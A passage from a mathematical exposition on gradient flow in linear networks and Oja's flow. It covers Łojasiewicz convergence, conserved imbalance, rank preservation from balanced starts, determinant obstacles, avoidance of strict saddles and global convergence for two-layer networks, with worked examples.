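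The sine term creates a spiral groove that winds infinitely often towards the circle. A flow that starts on the curve θ = 1/(1 − r²) stays on it. After ten turns it has reached r ≈ 0.992 and f ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁸. It comes arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle infinitely often, so it converges to none of them. The function is smooth but not analytic, because all its derivatives vanish on the circle although f is positive just inside it.

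Łojasiewicz's proof relies on an inequality that the hat violates. Near any point x*, an analytic function φ satisfies

‖∇φ(x)‖ ≥ c|φ(x) − φ(x*)|^μ

for some c > 0 and some exponent μ with 0 ≤ μ < 1. Take x* to be a point to which the path keeps returning, and shift φ so that φ(x*) = 0. While the path is near x*,

d(φ^{1−μ})/dt = −(1−μ)φ^{−μ}‖∇φ‖² ≤ −c(1−μ)‖∇φ‖.

Gradient flow moves at speed ‖∇φ‖, so integrating this inequality bounds the remaining path length by φ^{1−μ}/(c(1−μ)), which shrinks to zero with φ. Once the path is close enough to x* and φ is small enough, the remaining length is too short for the path to leave the neighbourhood, and it converges to x*.

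For the toy loss, the exponent μ = ½ works near the minima, because ‖∇L‖² = 2(x² + y²)L and x² + y² is at least 2 on the curve xy = 1. On the spiral of the hat, ‖∇f‖ is almost equal to f near the circle, which corresponds to the excluded exponent μ = 1, so the length of the path grows without limit, like −ln f.

Analyticity also links minima to stability. A critical point is a stable equilibrium if every flow that starts close enough to it stays close. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, prove that for analytic functions the stable equilibria are exactly the local minima. For functions that are only smooth, neither property implies the other. Every saddle of a linear network is therefore unstable, even a non-strict one. Instability only means that some nearby starts move away, so other flows can still converge to the saddle. In the toy example,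 the origin is unstable, yet every flow that starts on the line y = −x converges to it.

### Convergence from every start

The bound on the layers and Łojasiewicz's theorem together give the convergence theorem of Bah and colleagues. If XXᵀ has full rank, the gradient flow of the square loss exists for all time, stays bounded and converges to a critical point. This holds for every depth, every choice of widths and every starting point.

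Chitour and colleagues had proved convergence earlier under stricter conditions on the sizes. They assumed at least as many examples as inputs, at least as many inputs as outputs, and hidden layers at least as wide as the output, which excludes the autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer. They bound the weights by showing that g = ‖W_N‖² obeys

dg/dt ≤ −2C_0g^N + C_1(1 + g^{N−1}),

so that g falls whenever it is large. They also show that convergence is at least as fast as some negative power of t, and they warn that the usual name for such a result, "global convergence", refers to convergence from every start and not to convergence to a global minimum.

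The theorem does not determine which critical point the flow reaches, but because the flow conserves imbalance, the limit must have the same imbalance as the starting weights. All-zero weights have zero imbalance, so the flow can converge to the saddle at the origin only from balanced weights. This holds at any depth, including depths where the origin is a non-strict saddle.

For some starting points, the imbalance rules out convergence to a saddle. Suppose that in a two-layer network D = W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ has as many positive eigenvalues as there are outputs. Since D is conserved and W_2ᵀW_2 = D + W_1W_1ᵀ, the matrix W_2ᵀW_2 always has at least that many positive eigenvalues, so W_2 keeps full row rank even in the limit. The gradient with respect to W_1, which is W_2ᵀ∇ℓ(W), can then be zero only if ∇ℓ(W) = 0, so the limit is a global minimum. Chitour and colleagues prove a version for deeper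 networks whose hidden layers do not get wider towards the output, and in that case convergence is exponentially fast. These starting points fill a region of positive volume, but far from all of the weight space.

### Logistic loss, where no minimum exists

A classifier usually trains on a loss with no minimum. For a network with weights x and y and a single example with input 1 and a positive label, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^{−xy}), which falls towards zero as xy grows but never reaches it.

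The flow still conserves y² − x², and the loss is still analytic. But the convergence proof fails at the step that bounds the product xy, because here a small loss means a large xy. Łojasiewicz's theorem still applies in the form stated by Absil and colleagues, which doesn't assume a bounded path. Under that theorem, either the flow converges to a point or the norm of the weights tends to infinity, so the path cannot circle forever.

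Both outcomes occur in this example. The sum s = x + y obeys

ds/dt = s/(1 + e^{xy}).

If s starts at zero, the weights shrink to the origin, as they do under the square loss. The origin is again a saddle, but here it is the only critical point. If s starts at any other value, |s| grows, so the flow cannot converge to the origin and the norm must tend to infinity. Since (y − x)s is constant, y − x stays bounded while |s| tends to infinity, so xy = (s² − (y − x)²)/4 also tends to infinity. The loss therefore tends to zero from almost every starting point, even though the weights diverge. They grow very slowly, with xy increasing roughly like log t.

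For some data, a bound on the loss does bound W. This happens in two-class logistic regression when the inputs span their space and no linear classifier separates the classes, even if points may lie on the decision boundary. The argument for the square loss then applies unchanged, so the weights stay bounded and converge.

### Balanced starts and the flow of the product

The weights are balanced when every D_j is zero, and the conservation law then keeps them balanced. Then W_jW_jᵀ = W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1}, so all layers have the same nonzero singular values, and each layer's left singular vectors match the next layer's right singular vectors. If the product W has a singular value σ, each layer has the singular value σ^{1/N}.

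One can therefore compute the partial products in the gradient from W alone. For example, W_N···W_{j+1} multiplied by its own transpose equals (WWᵀ)^{(N−j)/N}. The product then follows its own equation,

dW/dt = −Σ_j (WWᵀ)^{(N−j)/N} ∇ℓ(W) (WᵀW)^{(j−1)/N},

where j runs from 1 to N. For a product of single numbers this is dw/dt = −N|w|^{2−2/N} ℓ′(w), which comes to a standstill at w = 0 whatever the slope of the loss there.

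For matrices, zero singular values cause the same standstill. Cohen and Razin split the gradient into components u_rv_sᵀ, formed from the singular vectors of W, and show that the equation multiplies each component by a factor that depends on the singular values σ_r and σ_s. The factor is zero exactly when both are zero. The flow therefore cannot create a singular component in directions that W does not already use.

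Bah and colleagues prove that, from a balanced start, W keeps its rank k at all finite times. They construct a network with a hidden layer of width k and balanced weights whose product initially equals W, and show that this product follows the same path as W. The narrow network's product cannot have rank above k, so neither can W. The same argument run backwards in time shows that the rank of W cannot fall.

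The matrices of rank k form a smooth curved surface in the space of all matrices, and on this surface the equation for W is itself a gradient flow. W moves in the direction that lowers ℓ fastest per unit of length, where length is measured with a Riemannian metric, which varies with the position of W. Bah and colleagues note that with the ordinary measure of length, the motion of W is not the gradient flow of any function.

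Without balance, the rank may not stay constant. In the toy example, the unbalanced start x = 0, y = 1 has product 0, but dx/dt = 1, so the rank rises from 0 to 1 immediately.

The rank can also drop in the limit. The exact solution starting from x = 1, y = −1 is x = −y = 1/√(2e^{2t} − 1). The product xy is negative at every finite time and tends to 0, so the flow converges to the saddle.

### Targets with a determinant of the wrong sign

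Suppose all the layers are square d × d matrices, and that at the start they are balanced and W is invertible. W then stays invertible, so its determinant, which changes continuously, is never zero and cannot change sign. If the target M has a determinant of the opposite sign, the flow cannot reach M, even in the limit.

When XXᵀ = I, the loss is at least σ_d²/2 at any matrix whose determinant is zero or has the wrong sign, where σ_d is the smallest singular value of M. By Eckart–Young, every singular matrix is at least σ_d away from M. A matrix whose determinant has the wrong sign is at least as far away, because the straight line between it and M contains a singular matrix.

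Setting every layer to the identity matrix is a natural balanced start. With two layers and the target diag(1, −1), the first diagonal entry of the product is correct from the beginning. The second behaves as in the toy example with the target's sign reversed, shrinking to 0. The flow converges to diag(1, 0), where the loss is ½, equal to the lower bound.

Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, prove a related result for gradient descent with steps of any size. If every layer starts at the identity, the number of layers is even, and the target is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue −λ, the loss never falls below λ²/2. Adding a penalty that pulls each layer towards the identity does not help.

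Their proof uses eigenvalues instead of determinants. Every layer starts as the identity and receives the same update, so the layers stay equal and share the eigenvectors of the target. If the number of layers is even, each eigenvalue of the product is an even power of a real number and cannot be negative. If it is odd, a large step could make an eigenvalue of the layers negative. Gradient flow prevents this at any depth, because an eigenvalue x of the layers obeys dx/dt = x^{N−1}(φ − x^N), where φ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the target, and the right-hand side is zero at x = 0.

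The eigenvalue argument excludes some targets that the determinant allows. The target diag(−1, −1) has determinant +1, yet the flow from the identity goes to the zero matrix, with a loss of 1. This obstacle comes from the symmetry of the identity start, whereas the determinant obstacle affects every balanced start whose determinant has the opposite sign to the target's. The network can represent the target in both cases. Bartlett and colleagues show that gradient descent from the identity learns every symmetric target with only positive eigenvalues if the network is deep enough and the steps are small.

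### Why almost every start can still succeed

None of this contradicts a theorem about almost every start, because the balanced weights have volume zero in weight space. In the toy example they are the two lines y = x and y = −x. Every start on y = −x fails, but a small displacement off that line changes the outcome. From (1, −0.99) the sum x + y is 0.01, so the flow reaches the minimum at which both weights are positive. The difference x² − y² stays at 0.0199, so the product changes sign when y reaches zero, at x ≈ 0.14. A balanced path could make that change only at the origin, where it would stop. The imbalance lets the flow go around the origin, though slowly if the imbalance is small.

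As Bah and colleagues point out, a theorem about almost every start in weight space therefore gives no information about a training scheme that always starts from balanced weights. For such schemes they measure volume within the set of products W(0) of rank k, and they conjecture that the rank drops in the limit only for a set of starts of volume zero, provided that k is at most the rank of M. The determinant argument refutes this conjecture when M is square and invertible, because every invertible W(0) whose determinant has the opposite sign to that of M loses rank in the limit, and these products have positive volume. In the toy example, which is the simplest case, every balanced start with a negative product ends at 0.

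## Strict saddles and why gradient flow almost never ends at one

In the toy example, a flow that starts on the line y = −x ends at the origin, but one that starts slightly off the line does not. More generally, for a loss with continuous second derivatives, the set of starting points from which gradient flow converges to a strict saddle has volume zero. For two-layer networks, this completes a proof that the flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

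For a family of strict saddles (saddles with a negative Hessian eigenvalue), the stable set consists of all starting points from which the flow converges to some member. A flow could also get ever closer to the family but keep moving along it without converging to any member. *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2026) defines separate, larger stable sets that include the starting points of such flows. The theorem below covers only flows that converge to a point.

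### The stable line of ½(xy − 1)²

Let u = x + y and v = x − y. The flow becomes

du/dt = (1 − xy)u and dv/dt = −(1 − xy)v.

The flow conserves uv, which equals x² − y². The stable set of the origin is the line x = −y, or u = 0.

Near the origin 1 − xy is close to 1, so u grows like eᵗ while v shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. These growth rates are the negatives of the Hessian eigenvalues at the origin, which are −1 along u and +1 along v. A path with a small nonzero u comes in close to the line u = 0, turns, and leaves close to the line v = 0.

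Any quadratic loss ½(λ_1z_1² + … + λ_dz_d²) behaves similarly, because the flow multiplies each coordinate z_i by e^{−λ_i t}. The flow converges only if every coordinate with a negative λ_i starts at zero, and these starting points form a subspace of lower dimension. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, begin with this case and point out that a general loss is almost quadratic near a saddle, but the flow can start anywhere. A proof has to extend the local result to all starting points, usually without a conserved quantity like uv.

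### The avoidance theorem

If L has continuous second derivatives on a space of d weights, and gradient flow exists for all positive times from every starting point, then the set of starting points from which the flow converges to a strict saddle has volume zero.

The proof follows the flow in steps of one unit of time. Let φ(z) be the point the flow reaches at time 1 when it starts at z, so applying φ n times gives the position at time n. The proof first treats a small ball around one saddle, then all the saddles together, and finally starting points far from the saddles.

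#### Points that never leave a small ball

Let p be a strict saddle with Hessian H. The derivative of φ at p is e^{−H}, which scales each eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ by e^{−λ}. This factor is greater than 1 exactly when λ is negative. Every displacement from p is the sum of a part b along the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues and a part a along the others. The map e^{−H} does not lengthen a, and it lengthens b by a factor of at least μ, for some μ > 1.

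In a small enough ball B around p, φ is close to this linear map. Suppose the displacement between two points in B has parts Δa and Δb, with Δb at least as long as Δa. After one step, the new Δb is at least μ − η times as long as the old Δb, and the new Δa is at most 1 + η times as long as the old Δb. The error η shrinks with the ball, so we can choose B small enough that 1 + η < μ − η.

Now suppose that the flow stays in B forever from two different points, and that Δb is at least as long as Δa. After one step Δb is the longer part, so the estimate applies again, and Δb grows by a factor greater than 1 at every step. It eventually exceeds the diameter of B, which is impossible. So Δb is shorter than Δa for any two different points from which the flow stays in B forever.

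In particular, two such points with the same a-part are the same point. The points that stay in B forever therefore lie on the graph of a function that gives b in terms of a, with slope at most 1. Such a graph has volume zero, just as a curve y = g(x) has no area.

Mathematicians call this graph a local centre-stable manifold, where "centre" refers to the directions with eigenvalue zero. Its dimension is the number of nonnegative eigenvalues of H, which is at most d − 1. By the general theorem, the graph is also smooth and tangent to the a-directions at p, but the proof here needs only its volume. The two-point argument is a shortened version of one that Achour and colleagues give in an appendix. In the toy example, a is v, b is u, and the graph is the line u = 0.

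#### A continuum of saddles

If there were only countably many saddles, it would be enough to show that each one's stable set has volume zero, because a countable union of such sets also has volume zero. Lee and colleagues assumed countably many saddles and left open whether the assumption was necessary. It fails for linear networks, whose saddles form continuous families. An uncountable union of sets of volume zero can fill the whole space, as parallel lines fill the plane.

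Panageas and Piliouras (2016) showed a few months later, in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, that the assumption is unnecessary. The graph for the ball B contains every point from which the flow stays in B, whether it converges to p or to another saddle in B, so one graph is enough for all the saddles in its ball. Countably many balls are enough to cover all the strict saddles, because each ball contains a smaller one that still contains p and whose centre has rational coordinates and whose radius is rational, and there are only countably many such smaller balls.

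Their example is the function

f(x, y, z) = 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z,

whose critical points form the line (½, w, 1 − w). At each of them the Hessian has the eigenvalues −2√2, 0 and 2√2, so all are strict saddles. The flow is linear and easy to solve. It converges exactly when

x − ½ = (y + z − 1)/√2.

The stable set of each saddle is a line, and these lines together fill the plane that the equation describes. This plane is also the centre-stable manifold of every saddle. It has dimension 2, the number of non-negative eigenvalues, so it has zero volume in three-dimensional space.

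#### Back to the start

Let B_1, B_2, … be the countable list of balls, and let S_i be the set of points from which the flow stays in B_i forever. If a trajectory converges to a strict saddle, that saddle lies in some B_i, and the trajectory stays in B_i from some integer time n onwards. Its position at time n is then in S_i, so its starting point is in the set of points that the flow carries into S_i in time n. It remains to show that this set has volume zero.

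The flow can run backwards, and the backward map is differentiable. Near any point, it therefore stretches distances by at most some factor K, so it sends a small ball of radius ρ into a ball of radius Kρ, whose volume is K^d times as large. Since S_i has volume zero, small balls of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. Their images cover the starting points in question and also have arbitrarily small total volume.

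From some points, the flow can't be traced back for time n. In the toy example, the flow traced backward from (1, −1) goes to infinity after about 0.35 time units. No trajectory starts n time units before such a point, so these points add nothing to the set of starts. Each pair of a ball i and a time n contributes a set of volume zero. There are countably many pairs, so the union also has volume zero, which proves the theorem.

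The last step depends on invertibility, because a map that isn't invertible could send a whole region to a saddle. Lee and colleagues, and Panageas and Piliouras, worked with gradient descent, which is invertible only if the steps are small enough relative to the curvature of the loss. In their joint paper, *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017), the two groups prove the result for any repeated map whose derivative is invertible everywhere, which covers several other optimisation methods. Bah and colleagues transferred it to gradient flow by applying it to the map that follows the flow for a short fixed time. That map is always invertible, so their version needs no condition on the curvature.

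### Four premises for global convergence

The theorem rules out strict saddles as end points, but it does not show that the flow ends at a global minimum. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The flow converges to a critical point.
2. Every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle.
3. Every such saddle is strict.
4. The start comes from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so that it lands in any given set of volume zero with probability zero.

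If the flow converges, its limit is a critical point. By the second and third premises, this point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Because the start is random, the avoidance theorem rules out a strict saddle with probability one, so the limit is almost surely a global minimum. Panageas and Piliouras state the corresponding result for gradient descent, where the limit is a local minimum.

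For two-layer networks with the square loss, the previous section established convergence, and the random start can be chosen to have a density. The two premises about critical points need more care. At a critical point, the product of the weight matrices keeps some singular components σ_iu_iv_iᵀ of the matrix M and drops the others. The earlier examples showed how to decrease the loss for one convenient choice of weights, but the same product has many other factorisations, including very unbalanced ones, and the saddle must be strict at each of them.

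Suppose first that the product keeps a component of strength σ_j and drops a stronger one of strength σ_i. Let Q rotate the output space by an angle θ so that u_j turns towards u_i, and let P rotate the input space by the same angle so that v_j turns towards v_i. Replace W_2 by QW_2 and W_1 by W_1Pᵀ. Whatever the factorisation, the loss changes by

−σ_j(σ_i − σ_j) sin²θ,

the same amount as in the earlier example. Because the gradient is zero at the critical point, the second derivative of the loss along this path depends only on the Hessian and the path's initial direction. It is negative, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

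Suppose next that the product keeps the strongest components but fewer of them than the layers allow, and let σuwᵀ be a component that it drops. There is a unit vector h in the hidden space with W_2h = 0 or W_1ᵀh = 0. Otherwise both layers would have rank equal to the hidden width, and so would their product. Bah and colleagues add tκuhᵀ to W_2 and (t/κ)hwᵀ to W_1, where t is small and κ is a positive number to be chosen. To second order in t, the loss changes by

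t²(½κ²‖W_1ᵀh‖² + ½κ⁻²‖W_2h‖² − σ).

One of the two norms is zero. If it is ‖W_2h‖, a small κ makes the remaining positive term less than σ, and if it is ‖W_1ᵀh‖, a large κ does. The change is then negative, so this saddle is strict too, however lopsided the weights are. (The rotation changes only the first and last layers and therefore works at any depth. The second construction needs exactly two layers, and for deeper networks the third premise fails.)

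All four premises therefore hold for two layers, and Bah and colleagues conclude that if XXᵀ has full rank, gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost every start. The theorem allows any layer widths and any outputs Y, so it covers the autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer, and it does not require distinct singular values. If XXᵀ is singular, the same conclusion follows by restricting W_1 to the span of the data, as in the convergence proof.

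For M = diag(3, 2, 1) with two hidden units, the network has 12 weights. The origin has six downhill directions, so its stable set has dimension 6. Each saddle that keeps the singular values 3 and 1 has only one downhill direction, so its centre-stable manifold has dimension 11, one less than the whole space. All these sets have volume zero, and from almost every start the loss falls to its minimum of 0.5.

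### Removing one premise at a time

#### Convergence

The function

f(x, y) = x/(1 + x²) + ½y²

has its global minimum at (−1, 0), where its value is −½. Its only other critical point is a strict saddle at (1, 0). If x is greater than 1 at the start, however, it grows without limit, and f falls towards 0 but never below it. These starts fill a half-plane. The function is analytic, so analyticity alone does not prevent such an escape. Linear networks with the square loss avoid it because the conserved imbalance keeps the weights bounded.

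#### No false minima

The avoidance theorem does not rule out gradient flow ending at a false minimum. For the weighted quadratic loss described earlier, with c = 3, the flow converges from almost every start, but from a region of starts with positive volume it converges to a false minimum.

#### Strictness

For f(x) = x³ the flow is dx/dt = −3x², and its solution is

x(t) = x(0)/(1 + 3x(0)t).

From every positive start, x tends to 0, so half of the line flows to the critical point even though f is lower just to the left of it. The second derivative at 0 is zero, so small displacements do not grow exponentially in either direction.

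The function x³ has no minimum, but x³ + x⁴/4 has a global minimum at x = −3, with value −6.75, and its flow still converges to 0 from every positive start. All the other premises hold here.

A critical point that is not strict need not attract a region of positive volume. The function y² − x⁴ has a non-strict saddle at the origin, because its Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Gradient flow gives dx/dt = 4x³, so any nonzero x moves away from 0, and only points on the line x = 0 converge to the origin. Without strictness, the outcome depends on the higher-order terms of the loss. Lee and colleagues note that deciding whether a critical point with a highly degenerate Hessian is a local minimum is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree four, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

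#### A start with a density

Some ordinary-looking random initializations always choose weights from a set of volume zero. If the two hidden units in the diag(3, 2, 1) example start with identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, their gradients are also identical, so the units stay identical and the product never has rank above 1. The loss then cannot fall below 2.5, even if the shared weights are random. These identical starts form a 6-dimensional subspace of the 12-dimensional weight space, which has volume zero.

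A starting distribution without a density can also be harmless. In the toy example, setting y = 0 and drawing x from a Gaussian confines the start to a line that meets the stable line x = −y only at the origin, so the flow still reaches a global minimum with probability one. The distribution only needs to give zero probability to the stable set of the saddles, and a density is a convenient way to guarantee this.

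### No rate and no distance from saddles

The avoidance theorem concerns only the limit of the flow. It does not bound how long the flow takes to leave a saddle or how close it comes to one along the way.

If the stable set of a saddle contains even one start other than the saddle itself, no bound on the time to escape the saddle can hold for almost every start. The flow from that one start converges to the saddle, so it is close to the saddle at any late enough time T. Since the flow depends continuously on where it begins, the flow from every start in a small enough ball around that one is also close to the saddle at time T. The ball has positive volume, so the flow from a Gaussian start has a positive, though possibly extremely small, probability of being within 0.001 of the saddle after a million units of time.

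In the toy example, the flow can pass very close to the saddle at the origin. The squared distance from the origin is (u² + v²)/2, which is at least |uv|, with equality when |u| = |v|. The flow conserves uv, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the path from (1, −1 + 10⁻⁶), so this path passes the origin at a distance of about 0.0014 before it turns towards the global minimum.

Lee and colleagues derive a rate for gradient descent, but it covers only the final approach to a minimum. The distance to the minimum shrinks exponentially if the exponent in Łojasiewicz's inequality is positive and at most ½, and like a power of the number of steps if the exponent is larger. The constants in these bounds depend on the path, so the bounds do not limit how long gradient descent spends near saddles beforehand.

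Gradient flow can also pass close to a saddle yet almost never end there in nonlinear networks. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use saddle avoidance to prove that, from almost every start, two units with the activation max(0, z) learn a target made of two such units. They also show that from small initial weights the flow typically first approaches a saddle where both units are the same.

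## Oja's flow and starting points of too low rank

The avoidance theorem shows that the starting points leading to a strict saddle have volume zero, but it does not describe them. For the flow that Erkki Oja introduced as a model of learning in a neuron, a short formula gives the limit from every starting point. Some of the starting points that lead to a saddle have too low a rank, while others have full rank but a badly placed column space.

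### Oja's rule for one neuron

A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the signals at both of its ends are strong. A linear neuron with inputs x and weights u has the output y = uᵀx, and the rule adds γyx to u, where γ is a small learning rate. Repeated often, this makes the weights grow without limit. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step and expanded the result for small γ. To first order this gives

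u ← u + γy(x − yu).

The term −γy²u keeps the length close to 1 without explicit rescaling.

Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance A. If the weights change slowly compared with the inputs, averaging gives the flow

du/dt = Au − (uᵀAu)u.

Oja uses theorems about stochastic approximation to connect the random updates to the flow. If the inputs meet certain conditions and γ falls like 1/t, the updates converge to a stable point of the flow.

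The length obeys d‖u‖²/dt = 2(uᵀAu)(1 − ‖u‖²), so it tends to 1 if A is positive definite. To find the direction, Oja wrote u in terms of the eigenvectors of A and divided each coefficient c_i by the coefficient c_1 of the top eigenvector. The factor uᵀAu affects all coefficients equally and cancels in the ratio, so c_i/c_1 changes exactly as e^{−(λ_1−λ_i)t}. If λ_1 > λ_2 and c_1 is nonzero at the start, u converges to the top eigenvector or its negative, depending on the sign of c_1.

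With two inputs, c_2/c_1 is the tangent of the angle θ between u and the top eigenvector, so

tan θ(t) = tan θ(0) e^{−(λ_1−λ_2)t}.

The second unit eigenvector, at 90 degrees, is a saddle. After a small displacement from it, the length returns to 1 but the angle moves away from 90 degrees. From a start 0.01 radians off this saddle, tan θ(0) is about 100, and the flow reaches 45 degrees when e^{(λ_1−λ_2)t} = 100. This takes about 4.6 time units if the eigenvalue gap is 1 and about 46 if it is 0.1. Getting from 45 degrees to within 0.01 radians of the top eigenvector takes the same time again. These times depend only on the gap, so they are the same for eigenvalues of 100 and 99.9 as for 1 and 0.9.

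### Several units and the reconstruction error

If several neurons followed this rule separately, all of them would end at the top eigenvector or its negative. Oja's rule for k units, from 1989, therefore subtracts from the input everything that the units jointly reconstruct:

u_j ← u_j + γy_j(x − Σ_i y_iu_i).

(Other networks keep their units apart through lateral inhibition.) With the weight vectors as the columns of U, the average motion is Oja's flow,

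dU/dt = (I − UUᵀ)AU.

If the columns of U are orthonormal at the start, they stay orthonormal. On such matrices the flow is the gradient flow of the reconstruction error E(U), half the average of ‖x − UUᵀx‖² over the inputs. For orthonormal columns E = ½(tr A − tr UᵀAU), so without any constraint the direction of steepest descent would be AU. Keeping the columns orthonormal requires subtracting U times the symmetric part of UᵀAU. Since A is symmetric, UᵀAU is too, and the result is AU − UUᵀAU. Yan, Helmke and Moore (1994) noted this gradient structure in *Global Analysis of Oja's Flow for Neural Networks*.

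For other matrices, minus the gradient of E is

(I − UUᵀ)AU + AU(I − UᵀU),

and Oja's flow lacks the second term. It is not the ordinary gradient flow of any other function either. With one column (x, y) and A = diag(2, 1), the flow has the components 2x − (2x² + y²)x and y − (2x² + y²)y. The derivative of the first with respect to y is −2xy, and the derivative of the second with respect to x is −4xy. For a gradient these would have to agree.

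Earlier literature concluded that Oja's flow is not a gradient flow at all, but Manton, Helmke and Mareels (2005), in *A dual purpose principal and minor component flow*, point out that this holds only for the ordinary measure of length. Yoshizawa, Helmke and Starkov (2001), in *Convergence Analysis for Principal Component Flows*, had found another measure of length, weighted by A, for which it is one. A substitution shows why. If A is positive definite, L = A^{1/2}U obeys

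dL/dt = (A − LLᵀ)L,

which is the gradient flow of the symmetric factorisation loss ¼‖A − LLᵀ‖² from the section on critical points. Oja's flow is therefore that flow in other coordinates. Convergence from every start carries over, and so do the strictness of the saddles and the convergence to a global minimum from almost every start.

### The equilibria and the start that leads to each

The equilibria also carry over. Dividing by A^{1/2} turns an eigenvector whose squared length is its eigenvalue into a unit eigenvector, so the columns of an equilibrium of Oja's flow are, up to a rotation, unit eigenvectors or zero.

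Of the seven families for A = diag(3, 2, 1) and two columns, only the three with two eigenvectors contain orthonormal matrices. The pair with eigenvalues 3 and 2 has error 0.5 and is the minimum, the pair with 3 and 1 has error 1 and is a saddle, and the pair with 2 and 1 has error 1.5 and is the maximum. In general there is one such family for each choice of k eigenvectors, and only the family for the top k is stable.

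The formula for the limit uses a k×k matrix M(t) with M(0) = I and dM/dt = −M(UᵀAU). Then

U(t) = e^{At}U(0)M(t),

since differentiating the right-hand side gives AU − U(UᵀAU). The determinant of M starts at 1 and changes at the rate −tr(UᵀAU) times itself, so it never reaches zero and M stays invertible. The column space of U(t) is therefore the column space of e^{At}U(0), and the rank of U never changes.

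Let the columns of V_k be the top k eigenvectors and those of V_⊥ the remaining ones. The matrix

T = (V_⊥ᵀU)(V_kᵀU)⁻¹

generalises tan θ, and it is zero exactly when the columns of U span the principal subspace. The flow multiplies its entry in row i and column j by e^{−(λ_j−λ_{k+i})t}. If λ_k > λ_{k+1}, every entry vanishes, the slowest like e^{−(λ_k−λ_{k+1})t}.

T exists only if det(V_kᵀU(0)) ≠ 0, and otherwise the flow cannot reach the principal subspace. If the determinant is zero and U(0) has rank k, some nonzero combination w of its columns is orthogonal to the principal subspace. The column space of U(t) then always contains e^{At}w, which stays orthogonal to the principal subspace. If U(0) has rank below k, its column space is too small from the beginning.

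Yan and colleagues proved that the flow converges exponentially to an equilibrium from every starting point, and they gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the limit to be the principal subspace. This confirmed Oja's conjecture that the flow converges to the principal subspace from almost every starting point. The conjecture follows from the determinant condition because the determinant is a nonzero polynomial in the entries of U(0), so it vanishes only on a set of volume zero.

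A starting point that leads to a saddle may not look unusual. For A = diag(3, 2, 1), suppose the starting matrix has columns (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Their difference is (0, 0, 2), which is orthogonal to the principal subspace, so the flow converges to a saddle whose column space is spanned by the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 3 and 1.

In 2001 Yoshizawa and colleagues described the stable sets of the other equilibria as an open problem. When the eigenvalues are distinct, the formula determines which family each start leads to. If the rows of U(0) in the eigenvector basis are added one at a time, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, the limit keeps the eigenvectors whose rows increase the rank. In the example, the rows are (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first and third rows increase the rank, so the limit keeps those two eigenvectors.

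### Matrices that are not symmetric

The formula U(t) = e^{At}U(0)M(t) does not require A to be symmetric. Tsuzuki and Ohki (2025), in *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices*, study the flow for any square matrix. This is useful in control theory, where the aim is to find the invariant subspace for the k eigenvalues with the largest real parts, because these govern the slowest-decaying or fastest-growing motions of a linear system. Earlier work had shown convergence only from nearby starting points and had not ruled out other limiting behaviour.

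Their theorem has the same form as the one for symmetric matrices. The top k×k block of U(0), written in the basis of eigenvectors, must be invertible. If the real parts of the k-th and the next eigenvalue differ, the columns then converge exponentially to a basis of the dominant subspace, at a rate arbitrarily close to that difference. They illustrate this with a single-column U and the matrix whose rows are (1, 1, 2), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), which has eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1. The bad starting points on the unit sphere form the circle where it meets the plane spanned by the second and third eigenvectors. This plane is not perpendicular to the top eigenvector, although it would be for a symmetric matrix.

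Tsuzuki and Ohki also conclude that the good starts have full volume among the orthonormal matrices. They prove that the good starts form an open and dense set and infer that the rest has volume zero. This inference is not valid in general, since some closed sets without interior have positive volume. The conclusion is still correct, because the bad starts are all zeros of a determinant that is analytic and not identically zero.

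When A is not symmetric, the flow loses the gradient structure that guaranteed convergence to a point. For example, if A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), then uᵀAu = 0 for every u, so a single unit vector obeys du/dt = Au and moves around the unit circle forever. The eigenvalues ±i have equal real parts, so there is no gap at k = 1.

Orthonormal columns can also be unstable. For A = diag(1, −1) and a single column u = (0, a) with a > 1, the second entry grows without limit, because uᵀAu is negative and pushes the length of u away from 1. Replacing A by A + cI, with c large enough to make its symmetric part positive definite, prevents this. The shift does not change the flow on orthonormal matrices, and from any other start of full rank it makes the columns converge exponentially fast to orthonormality. In simulations, numerical errors made the unshifted flow drift away from orthonormal columns,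 while the shifted flow returned to them.

### The flow that also learns the eigenvalues

The factorisation flow dU/dt = (A − UUᵀ)U has the same column space as Oja's flow at every moment if both start from the same U(0). This is because the formula U = e^{At}U(0)M also holds for the factorisation flow, with M now obeying dM/dt = −M(UᵀU). Absil (2004) gives the general reason in *Continuous-time flows on quotient spaces for principal component analysis*. The motion of the column space depends only on the part of dU/dt that is orthogonal to the columns, and this part is the same for both flows. The column space follows the steepest ascent of the variance it captures.

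Oja's flow yields only the subspace, while the factorisation flow also yields the variances within it. With A = diag(3, 2, 1) and two columns, UUᵀ converges to diag(1, 1, 0) under Oja's flow and to diag(3, 2, 0) under the factorisation flow. Neither flow singles out the individual eigenvectors as columns, because both commute with rotations of the columns. Variants of Oja's flow that treat the columns unequally do converge to individual eigenvectors. *Convergence of Oja's online principal component flow* (2022), for example, solves such a variant one column at a time, again starting by factoring out e^{At}.

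### Low rank at the start, at a saddle and at a minimum

"Rank-deficient" can describe the starting weights, a saddle or a minimum, and the consequences differ.

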